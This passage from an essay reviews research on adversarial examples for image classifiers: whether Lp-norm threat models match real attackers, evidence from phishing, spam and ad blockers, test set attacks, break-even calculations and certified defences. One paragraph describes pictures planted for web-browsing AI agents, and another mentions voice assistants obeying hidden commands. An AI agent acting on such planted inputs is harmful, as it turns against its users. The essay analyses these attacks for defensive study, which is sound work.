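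The same tests contain some of the best evidence that L∞ training carries over to other norms. At these small budgets, an L∞-trained MNIST network kept 95.3% accuracy under attacks in all three norms, compared with 11.5% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 47.5% and 11.4%, and L∞ training even did better than training on all three norms, which reached 42.9%. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not proven guarantees, but they suggest that much of the failure on Mądry's MNIST network comes from the larger budgets used to test it.

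### Rotations and shifts

All but the smallest rotations and shifts move an image outside the Lp ball. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time.

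| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst shift | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Worst rotation | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Worst combination | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

L∞ training made the network much worse at handling shifts on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely unrelated, and found that the damage from combining pixel changes and rotations is roughly the sum of the damage from each. Tramèr and Boneh found that robustness doesn't carry over in the other direction either. Networks they trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L∞ attacks on both datasets.

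The attack methods developed for the ball didn't carry over either. Gradient-based search works well in an L∞ cube, but when it was used to find rotations and shifts that fool the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was still 62.7%. Trying ten random rotations and shifts per image reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and the full search reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many small peaks as an image rotates, and gradient-based search gets stuck on them.

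Training directly on rotated and shifted images helped far more. For each image, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift. Accuracy under the worst combination rose to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, where an ordinary network scored 31.4%.

### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Defenders can train on rotations only if they expect them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore tested networks on attacks they had not been trained on. Besides L1 changes and warping, the test uses four new attacks. One alters the frequencies stored in a JPEG file, and the others add fog, snow or a striped noise texture. Each attack searches for the version that does the most harm. This search matters because random versions of the new attacks hardly affected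 the classifiers, and light snow placed by an attack caused more errors than heavy random snow.

Kang and colleagues ran each attack at six strengths. They divided a network's total accuracy by the best that networks trained against that very attack could achieve, and multiplied by 100. The unforeseen score is the average over the six attacks. On ImageNet-100, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 255:

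| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ of 16 and L2 of 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Kang and colleagues' figures are more encouraging than their conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Training at an L∞ budget of 4 tripled the score against unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. L2 training helped against every attack except fog.

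More worryingly, as the L∞ budget increased from 4 to 16, the L∞ score rose by 17 points while the unforeseen score fell by almost 5. Anyone who tested only under L∞ would have taken this for progress. Adding L∞ training to L2 training doubled the computation and brought almost no improvement.

The average also doesn't measure how well a network does against an attacker who can pick the best attack for each image. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image only if the network classified it correctly under all five of their attacks, an L∞-trained network scored 0.5%.

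Other methods raised the unforeseen score less, but without the loss of clean accuracy. Mixing random distortions into the training images raised one ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2, and training another on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, still starts from the complaint that most defences are tested against the same attack used to train them.

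### Natural corruptions and recent comparisons

Blur, fog and sensor noise also occur without an attacker. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier studies that found a similar pattern for such corruptions, with no single classifier doing best on all of them.

Training data also matters here. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares large image models trained on different datasets. The most robust model, trained on a combination of several high-quality sources, failed on fewer than 30% of images even at the highest of five levels of corruption. A larger dataset without quality control brought little benefit.

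Robustness to computer-generated blur or snow may not carry over to real photographs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests networks on 12 norm-bounded attacks and 11 corruptions, notes that the two were only weakly correlated in earlier work on networks trained from scratch.

A broad recent comparison of threat models comes from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). It reports how networks trained on a single kind of attack did against 12 kinds:

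| Trained on | Clean | Same attack | L2 | L∞ | Average of 12 | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 93.6% | 67.5% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Snow | 95.9% | 92.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| JPEG changes | 90.3% | 73.5% | 56.5% | 21.5% | 42.3% | 0.1% |

Robustness to changes not defined by Lp norms can also carry over poorly. The network trained on snow was very robust to snow but had almost no robustness to small pixel changes. JPEG training carried over best to L2, perhaps because limiting the change to a picture's frequencies also limits the change to its pixels.

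Adding a term to the training objective improved these results. At its strongest setting, the term raised the recolouring network's average from 38.7% to 49.2% and its accuracy against all 12 attacks from 0% to 6.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 86.5%.

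## Whether attackers need their changes to go unnoticed

The fourth premise of the security argument is that attackers need to go unnoticed, which would give them a reason to keep their changes small.

Gilmer and colleagues, who had fooled Mądry's MNIST network by ignoring the size limit, checked whether attackers of real systems need their changes to go unnoticed. They found well over fifty papers on defences that use the standard rules, in which the attacker is given a random image and can change it only within a small Lp budget. They then looked for real attackers who work under those rules.

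### Five kinds of freedom

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by the requirements the finished input must meet and by who chooses the unaltered image they start from.

| Kind of attack | Starting point | Requirement | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Assigned | People can't tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Assigned | The result still shows the same thing, such as the same person | Pirated streams of a boxing match |
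| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | People would take it for an ordinary input | A banned visitor passing cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Image spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the discussion of human vision, indistinguishable changes were called undetectable, non-suspicious inputs inconspicuous, and content-preserving changes harmless. If an attacker starts with a photograph of a particular cat, a content-preserving attack must produce an image of that same cat, while a content-constrained attack can use any cat.

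Whether an attacker must start from a particular image matters as much as how the result looks. Spam researchers had already distinguished spammers who must deliver one particular message from those who are happy to get any advertisement through. Robust accuracy describes only attackers who must use the image they are given. If a classifier withstands attack on 75% of images and an attacker may try ten unrelated ones, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

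### Who looks at the altered input

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that compares streams with the original broadcast. The viewers know the stream is pirated and want it to continue, so they put up with cropping, added borders or footage filmed from a television screen. The picture has to stay watchable, but it can still change far more than the Lp balls usually used would allow. People who post intimate images to harass someone face a similar limit, because the victim must remain recognisable. Their viewers are bystanders, who also have no original for comparison.

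Senders of image spam often design the whole picture to get an advertisement past the filter, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Gilmer and colleagues do accept some older spam research that limits the number of changes, because it gives a realistic reason for the limit. They also praise a filter designed to withstand the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time.

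Malware only has to run and do its harm, and nobody looks at the file. Two papers on defences nevertheless limited how many of a malicious file's features an attacker could change. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would start with a random file from the defender's data and then limit how many changes they made. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. Carlini (2021) wrote that "Lp perturbations don't matter" in a set of slides listing what is different about malware.

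A norm can still be useful when no person inspects the input, if it measures something other than visibility. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) studied systems that detect intruders from features of network traffic, such as the protocol and round-trip time. They point out that measures tuned to human perception have no meaning for such data. They chose L0, which counts the changed features, because an attacker may control only some of them. Limiting the count alone would have allowed impossible traffic, such as a service running under a protocol that doesn't support it, so they added rules about which values can occur together. These constraints had little to do with concealment, and they did not make the detector safe. Even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded.

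The thief with a stolen phone has the most freedom. If the phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face, the thief can hold any object they can build in front of the camera, as often as the phone allows, with no one watching. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on one such phone.

Concealment does matter when an input must not look suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues imagine cameras that compare every face with a list of banned visitors, while guards who don't know the banned faces watch for odd behaviour. A banned visitor needs a disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face, but it can look like anyone's. The guards never saw the undisguised face, so its distance from the disguise doesn't matter. Another example is a voice assistant that obeys a command hidden in an advertisement. The attacker needs to hide the command only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm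 it aloud.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker needed an indistinguishable change. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may stay usable for longer. But if no indistinguishable change works, they can make a more visible one or start with a different image.

Five people carried out this search in 2018, and they describe their cases as sketches that don't reflect a full understanding of each system. Their search can't show that no such attacker exists. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) takes a compatible view. It says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and reports that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

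### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign an attacker has altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues compare this attack with cruder ways to get the same result.

Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise in machine learning and a good deal of effort. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and it may fail on the car's actual network. Knocking the sign over, putting a bag over it or covering it with a picture of another sign takes no expertise and works in any light. The best-known physical attacks on stop signs used conspicuous stickers anyway, so they fit the standard rules only if we measure them by L0 and allow a fairly large budget.

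Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car must therefore cope with missing stop signs even when there is no attacker. Solving that problem would also remove much of the danger from adversarial signs. A classifier that withstands tiny changes but misses ordinary signs more often could make the car less safe.

A subtle attack does have an advantage over knocking the sign down, because it may last longer. Human drivers and road crews will notice a fallen sign and can report it or put it back up, while a pattern that people ignore might stay in place for months. An attacker who wanted to harm only self-driving cars, or to avoid an investigation, could have good reason to prefer the pattern. But the altered sign only has to be inconspicuous, since passers-by won't compare it with a photograph of the clean one and are used to dirt, scratches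 and stickers. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's summary of the argument, suggests putting a fake tree branch in front of the sign. That would be an enormous change in any Lp norm, yet few people would find it suspicious.

An earlier study had made patterned glasses that let the wearer pass as someone else to a face recognition system. Gilmer and colleagues similarly consider a guarded checkpoint that admits only approved people. The guard could compare the visitor with the picture the system has matched, which would expose someone wearing the glasses. A good prosthetic mask might fool both the guard and the system, so a capable attacker would prefer it. If there is no guard, the attacker does not need an inconspicuous disguise.

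Some attacks on face recognition make the attacker easier to spot. In one, the attacker wears a hat with a printed sticker that stops a system from recognising the face. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), object that observers can tell from the obvious sticker that the wearer is trying to hide. The hat also worked much less well on recognition models other than the one it was designed to fool.

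Gilmer and colleagues dismiss two more scenarios because people already check the machine's answer. A driver might alter a number plate slightly to make traffic cameras misread it, but a misread plate can lead to human review. Obscuring the plate defeats both the camera and the reviewer. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. If an employee then finds that the cheque doesn't match the transaction, the bank will reverse the transaction sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery, so ordinary forgery may be the better choice.

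### Ad blockers as a counterexample

The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues concerns ad blockers. These traditionally recognise advertisements from a page's code and web addresses, and publishers respond by changing the code. Some developers therefore built blockers that use image recognition to find advertisements on the page as a user sees it.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, argue that such blockers fit the standard threat model perfectly. Their argument covers each part of the model:

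- The attacker knows the classifier. The blocker runs on users' own computers, so a publisher can download it and study it.
- The starting point is fixed. A publisher wants to show today's page with an advertiser's current campaign, and an advertising network can't keep drawing new advertisements until one gets through.
- Visitors should notice nothing. Publishers earn money from visitors and don't want to spoil the page for them. Regulations also require advertisements to be recognisable as such, so the attacker can't simply remove the label "Sponsored".

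Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers, some from existing blockers and some they built themselves. Against classifiers that examine separate frames of a page, L∞ changes of 2/255 or 4/255 succeeded every time. They also attacked a detector that reads a screenshot of the whole page, which is harder because the publisher can't edit the advertisement and the advertising network can't edit the article around it. One attack laid a 99% transparent mask over the page and hid every advertisement in the test pages from the detector. The mask can change each value by at most 1% of the range, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

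These budgets are small enough that the changes could plausibly go unnoticed. They are no larger than some of the attack noise that attentive people only just noticed in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, and visitors to a news site have no original for comparison.

But the ball describes only part of what the publisher can do. Tramèr and colleagues call a small norm "a sufficient condition for imperceptibility", and one of their own attacks, on average hashing, shows that it isn't necessary. Average hashing shrinks an image to a fixed size and records which pixels are brighter than the mean, so small pixel noise hardly affects it. The attack defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to a logo. The new file has different dimensions from the old one, so the norm of their difference isn't defined, but the logo looks identical on the page. A blocker that was robust inside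 every usual ball could still fail against a change like this.

Publishers may also need less concealment than the standard model assumes. A visitor who never sees the unaltered page can't tell that the background is a slightly different shade, and publishers redesign their pages anyway. The publisher needs the page to work normally and the advertisement to still sell. Invisible changes are a safe way to achieve this, but many visible changes would also work. To detect blockers, for example, publishers can add harmless bait that a blocker will mistake for an advertisement. The bait is new content and only has to be unobtrusive. Tramèr and colleagues made a small page footer that set off their detector on 19 of 20 pages.

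One of their attacks has even looser requirements. A social network user posts an altered picture that makes the blocker hide somebody else's post. The attacker can start from any picture, and other users need only find the result unremarkable.

In practice, Facebook repeatedly changed the code behind its "Sponsored" label to confuse the ad blocker uBlock, while users continued to see the same label. As Tramèr and colleagues say, Facebook needed to leave the page looking the same. Ad blocking is therefore a sound example of the fourth premise, and Carlini's slides also list it as a real system with a good threat model. But it only partly supports the Lp ball, because Facebook didn't change any pixels.

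### Protected artworks and pictures aimed at AI agents

An artist might alter a painting before posting it online, to make it harder for an AI system to learn from or imitate. The starting point is fixed, since the artist wants to publish that painting. The alteration must not spoil it, but the artist decides what counts as spoiling. The same faint texture may be acceptable in a stormy sea but not on a face. An L∞ limit treats the two alike, so a perceptual distance, or the artist's own eye, would describe the constraint better. The artist also has no reason to stay inside a ball if a larger change looks fine.

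An attacker could place a picture where an AI agent that browses the web or reads a screen will see it. The picture can look like anything if the agent works alone, but it should look ordinary if a person is also watching. Even then, the attacker can usually choose or create the picture, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Making a small change to an innocent photograph is only one way to produce such a picture, so a defence against small changes would leave the other ways open. An Lp ball would come closer to describing the whole constraint if the attacker had to alter a picture that the user already knew well, such as a company's logo.

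### What known attackers have done

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from what a sensible attacker would do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team from both industry and universities, looked for evidence of what attackers actually do and concluded that they use simple tactics.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest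 and found tricks that had been known for decades.

PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives counts for the low-effort changes that experts found on phishing pages of this kind. The most common were a different style for the company's name (25 cases), a blurred logo (23) and a cropped one (20). In 16 cases the company's name was missing. These changes got past a model that compares a page's appearance with that of known brands, although other parts of the detection system still caught the pages.

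A phishing page has to look genuine to its victim, who may be suspicious and has a lot to lose, but it doesn't have to stay within a fixed distance of the real page. Even a visibly blurred logo works, because victims rarely have the real page open beside the fake one. The attacker also chooses which brand to imitate and can build the page from scratch.

The evidence has an important gap because Apruzzese and colleagues studied only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A skilled gradient-based attack could make a detector confidently wrong, and such a page would never have reached the experts. The incident database has the same weakness, since people can report only the attacks they discover, and a good invisible attack is hard to discover. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their slides, where they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer,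 "We cannot prove it (yet)."

They also studied CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, a contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past seven detection models. The rules required each altered page to look exactly the same in a browser as before, which makes it an example of Gilmer's indistinguishable change. An Lp ball around the page's image would not have helped the contestants, because they had to change the source code and leave the image alone. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries to the models and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Query counts, the usual measure of the effort an attack takes, therefore leave out the time that people spend on it.

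Academic research rarely measures such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. This omission matters for the fourth premise because an attacker whose visible method works has no reason to spend more money or effort on a subtle one.

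More recent reviews have found much the same. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list of attacks on AI systems, and none involved a small, hidden change to a picture. The clearest crime was at a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pose as other people, and obtained $77 million. Their forgeries had to resemble real faces, but they had no original video to stay close to. In another case, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that it associated with harmless programs. The changes only had to leave the malware working. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases where a more robust model was needed, because home users can buy the product and take it apart.

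*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, reports that there is still no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients. It relies on Apruzzese's work for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence.

Attackers may make small or large changes whether or not they compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The absence of gradients from incident reports is therefore weak evidence about the size of attackers' changes. The phishing pages, spam and pirated videos themselves are stronger evidence against the fourth premise, because the changes in them are plainly visible.

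Attackers could come to prefer subtle attacks if these became easier to carry out. The nearly transparent mask that Tramèr and colleagues made to fool ad blockers was a file of about 20 kilobytes. Making it took expertise, but any publisher could have copied it onto a page without knowing how it worked.

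## Whether norm-bounded robustness makes a deployed system more secure

The conclusion of the security argument is that robustness within the norm ball amounts to security. This could be true even if the premises are weak, because a defence can help for reasons its designers never gave. We can also test it directly by examining what happens to a whole system when its designers replace an ordinary classifier with a robust one.

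### Necessary or sufficient for what?

Critics of Lp norms sometimes call them "neither necessary nor sufficient", a phrase with two meanings. One is that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy can look alike despite being far apart in Lp distance, while other pairs can be close but look different. Sharif and colleagues argued for both parts of this claim.

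A system is secure here if attackers can't get what they want from it with the resources they are willing to spend. Robustness within an Lp-norm ball would be necessary for security if every secure system had to contain a classifier with that robustness, and sufficient if every system containing such a classifier were secure. A distance metric that perfectly matched human vision would solve the problem of measuring visual similarity, but it wouldn't settle whether robustness makes a system secure, because attackers may be free to make changes that anyone can see.

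A system can be secure without robustness. This is true of a bank's cheque-reading software if an employee checks every reading before the bank releases the money. Even if changes of 1/255 always fool the software, a fraudster gains nothing by altering pixels. Ordinary forgery may still work, but it would work just as well against a robust network.

Gilmer and colleagues describe other safeguards outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and the iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map as well as a picture. Companies often assume that a determined attacker can fool their statistical malware detectors, so they use the detectors where attackers have little reason to try, or to send malicious files to the right experts.

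A system can be robust to norm-bounded changes and still be insecure. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) gives the example of a detector of faked photographs that is right about 99% of a collection of real and fake images. Even if no change within the budget ever altered its answer, someone who wanted to damage a political cause could upload different fakes from anonymous accounts until one passed, then spread that one widely. Perfect robustness would even help the attacker a little, since every image within the budget of the successful fake would pass too. Goodfellow adds that the detector's approval makes the fake more credible than it would be without a detector.

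Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend a weaker claim, that Lp robustness is a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. This is plausible for a classifier that works without any other check and whose input pixels the attacker controls, such as a visual ad blocker, but less plausible for the bank. Mangal and colleagues accept that models are usually parts of larger systems, and that few researchers have studied whether a robust model makes those systems secure. But they cite formal analyses of vision-based physical systems, which suggest that a more robust perception model can make the whole system safer.

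### Submitting ordinary images until one fails

The attack on the fake detector is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence with less than 100% clean accuracy is vulnerable to this unless something limits the number of attempts or the choice of images.

A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images helps an attacker who simply submits such images until one is misclassified. If the classifier mislabels a share *e* of them, the attacker needs 1/*e* attempts on average. Mądry's normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 4.8%, so the attacker would need about 21 images. The adversarially trained version had an error rate of 12.7%, which reduces this to about 8. With ten attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 74%.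 Gilmer and colleagues list 11 papers whose defences increase the error rate on unaltered images, and conclude that we should assume such an increase makes a system less secure.

People carry out attacks of this kind without any expertise. Users of "Not Hotdog", a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted its mistakes on Twitter, though they knew nothing about its parameters or training data. Gilmer and colleagues collected several of these mistakes, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

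Lower error rates may not stop a more capable attacker. Some of the same researchers found that, on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier's error rate was below one in 100 million. Nobody has shown that this holds for photographs.

The test set attack is much weaker when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow estimates its success rate in that case by dividing the model's error rate by the number of classes. At an error rate of 2%, finding any mistake takes about 50 attempts, but finding a particular one takes about 500 with ten classes and 50,000 with a thousand. In speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence, the attack hardly works even against an undefended model.

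### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, one of the five people who wrote the 2018 critique, disagreed with the others about how errors affect security, and his view appears in a separate subsection of the paper. The others argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow replied that the volume usually doesn't matter, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them.

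A classifier could be easy to exploit even if its errors occupy very little volume in input space. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image, which is a single point and has no volume. Yet most undefended networks misclassify it, and anyone with the gradient can compute it.

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow developed the argument about repetition. Once the attacker has found one mistake, they can submit the same image for as long as the model stays in use. If the attacker makes *m* submissions, the expected share that succeed is about

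$$1-\frac{1}{em}$$

With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 submissions, an attacker needs about 50 submissions to find a misclassified image and succeeds with the other 9,950, a success rate of 99.5%. The success rate would stay below 5% only if the classifier made no more than about one mistake in every 9,500 ordinary images. For many tasks, even the best possible classifier probably makes more mistakes than that, because some images are ambiguous.

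The repeated attack therefore defeats the remedy favoured by the other four, reducing errors on ordinary images. It also defeats adversarial training and certified defences, because both produce a fixed model. Robust accuracy measures the worst case over changes to each image but averages over starting images, and a repeating attacker needs only one starting image on which the model fails.

Goodfellow suggested working toward a model that keeps changing after deployment. The simplest version stores every input it has seen and refuses to classify repeats. Goodfellow offered this only as an illustration. A spam filter built this way would refuse to classify the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people, and an attacker with a private copy of the model could collect thousands of different misclassified inputs in advance and use each once.

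Whether the repeated attack works depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. At a guarded gate with face recognition, an attacker who tries a new pair of patterned glasses every day will probably get arrested. The ordinary robustness figure is useful here, because a low error rate on altered faces deters people from trying. If attackers can buy the same system and test it at home, the figure instead measures the share of people who could get through with the right glasses, and so how hard it will be to recruit one. Goodfellow's criticism is strongest for online services that allow anonymous and nearly free attempts, and Gilmer's advice to reduce ordinary errors makes more sense where failure has serious consequences.

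### How common attacks must be before robustness pays

Goodfellow also objected to both of the usual ways of testing, because clean accuracy is measured with no attacker and robust accuracy with an attacker always present. Most systems are attacked only some of the time, so a designer needs to know how common attacks must be before a robust model makes fewer mistakes overall.

Let ρ be the share of inputs that an attacker alters. If a model has clean accuracy *a* and robust accuracy *r*, its overall accuracy is

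$$(1-\rho)\,a + \rho\, r$$

Use the subscript 1 for the undefended model and 2 for the robust one. The robust model is better when

$$(1-\rho)\,a_2 + \rho\, r_2 > (1-\rho)\,a_1 + \rho\, r_1$$

Collecting the terms gives ρ(r₂ − r₁) > (1 − ρ)(a₁ − a₂). The left side is what the robust model gains on attacked inputs, and the right side is what it loses on the rest. Solving for ρ gives the break-even share:

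$$\rho > \frac{a_1-a_2}{(a_1-a_2)+(r_2-r_1)}$$

Suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and a robust model has 87% and 46%, which is close to Mądry's results on CIFAR-10. The robust model loses 8 points on clean inputs and gains 46 on attacked ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than 8/54 of inputs, or about 15%, are attacked.

| Share of inputs attacked | Undefended model | Robust model |
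|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| 14.8% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 74.7% |

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula from a game between an attacker and a defender. It puts the break-even share for Mądry's network at about 17%. The difference from 15% would disappear if the undefended network kept about 7% accuracy under attack instead of none.

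Samsinger and colleagues also model the attacker's choices. If the attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, a rational attacker will alter every input they can. The defender's decision then depends mainly on the share of inputs the attacker controls, which could realistically be as low as 1%, according to the paper. At that share, the undefended model would be the better choice even though the attacker alters every input they control.

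Better defences have lowered the share of inputs that attackers must alter before a robust model becomes more accurate overall than an undefended one. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's 2026 list would overtake an undefended network with 99% clean accuracy and no robustness once attackers altered about 7% of inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues give a similar figure, 7.1%, for ImageNet, based on a graph they reproduce from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logit pairing is a form of adversarial training that also pushes the network to give an image and its attacked version similar scores. On the graph, the network trained this way does better than an undefended one when attackers alter at least 7.1% of inputs. A third network, trained with ordinary adversarial training, has higher clean accuracy than the logit pairing network and is more robust than the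 undefended one, but whatever share of inputs attackers alter, one of the other two does better.

The 7.1% break-even share depends heavily on the accuracies used to calculate it. The first version of the logit pairing paper reports that the defended network had 72% clean accuracy and 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% under attack for normal training. If the undefended network had 78.3% clean accuracy, as a network of the same design did in Kurakin's earlier tests, the break-even share would be about 19%. It would be 7.1% only if the defense lowered clean accuracy by about two points, so the graph probably uses other measurements.

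In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 steps, whereas the original tests had used at most 10. Accuracy at the same budget of 16/255 fell to 0.6%. Kannan's team accepted this result but said that the published numbers came from different, unreleased models. If 0.6% is right, the defence gains nothing under attack, so its loss of clean accuracy would not be justified however often inputs were attacked.

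The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- A mistake on an attacked input costs as much as any other mistake. If it costs *c* times as much, the gain in the formula is multiplied by *c*. With *c* = 10, the break-even share in the first example falls from 15% to 1.7%.
- Attackers stay inside the ball. If they use large visible changes instead, the gain may be close to zero and the break-even share close to 100%.
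- Attackers take the images they are given. Someone who can choose or repeat images will do better against both models than the formula predicts.
- The share of attacked inputs is the same for both models, though a robust model might discourage some attackers.

The first assumption favours the undefended model wherever attacks are especially harmful, as they may be at a secure gate, while the second and third favour the robust model. A break-even share is therefore a starting point for a decision about a particular system, and a designer needs an estimate of the harm an attack would do in order to use it.

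### What a certificate guarantees after deployment

A certificate avoids one of these problems, because no stronger attack can later overturn it. Mangal and colleagues see this as a way out of the long contest between new defences and new attacks. A deployed system could try to certify its answer to each input and refuse to answer when certification fails.

Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′, and the system receives only x′. It labels x′ "speed limit" and certifies that label within a radius *R*. If the change was no larger than *R*, then x lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have labelled x "speed limit" too. The certificate therefore proves that no change of size *R* or less altered the label.

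Even with a certified radius of *R*, the model's answer can be wrong. The attacker may have moved the image further than *R*, or the model may have been wrong about the original image x. Errors on unaltered images can be common. The CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein certified for several norms mislabelled 47% of them. A deployed system, unlike a benchmark, has no known label to check its answer against. The model can also be right about the original and wrong about the altered image, as when a certified MNIST network gave the same answer for an altered image that people labelled differently from the original.

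*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks that exploit the first gap. The attacks altered ImageNet images so that certified models misclassified them, with a larger certified radius for the wrong class than for the original. If the certificates were valid, each change must have been larger than the radius certified for the wrong class, since otherwise the original image would have received the same label. The attacks therefore don't refute the proofs. But Vo and colleagues report that the changes can still be small and imperceptible, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of safety would be misled.

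Cullen and colleagues (2025) make the broader case in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. One of their objections is that certification offers "detection without distinction". A failed certificate shows at most that a nearby input may get a different answer. It can't show whether an attacker has just moved the image across a boundary or an innocent image happens to be close to one, so a system that refuses to answer when certification fails will reject both. They also argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to trust a model more than they should.

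Publishing certificates can also help attackers, because anyone who knows the certified radius can rule out smaller changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this kind of information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. An operator could keep the radius secret, but an attacker with a copy of the model could compute it anyway.

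There seems to be no direct published reply to the 2025 paper by Cullen and colleagues, and Mangal and colleagues published their defence of certification two years earlier. The two positions are partly compatible, because Mangal and colleagues describe certification as a local guarantee against bounded changes, and Cullen and colleagues object to treating that guarantee as security. They disagree more about whether certification is useful enough to deploy.

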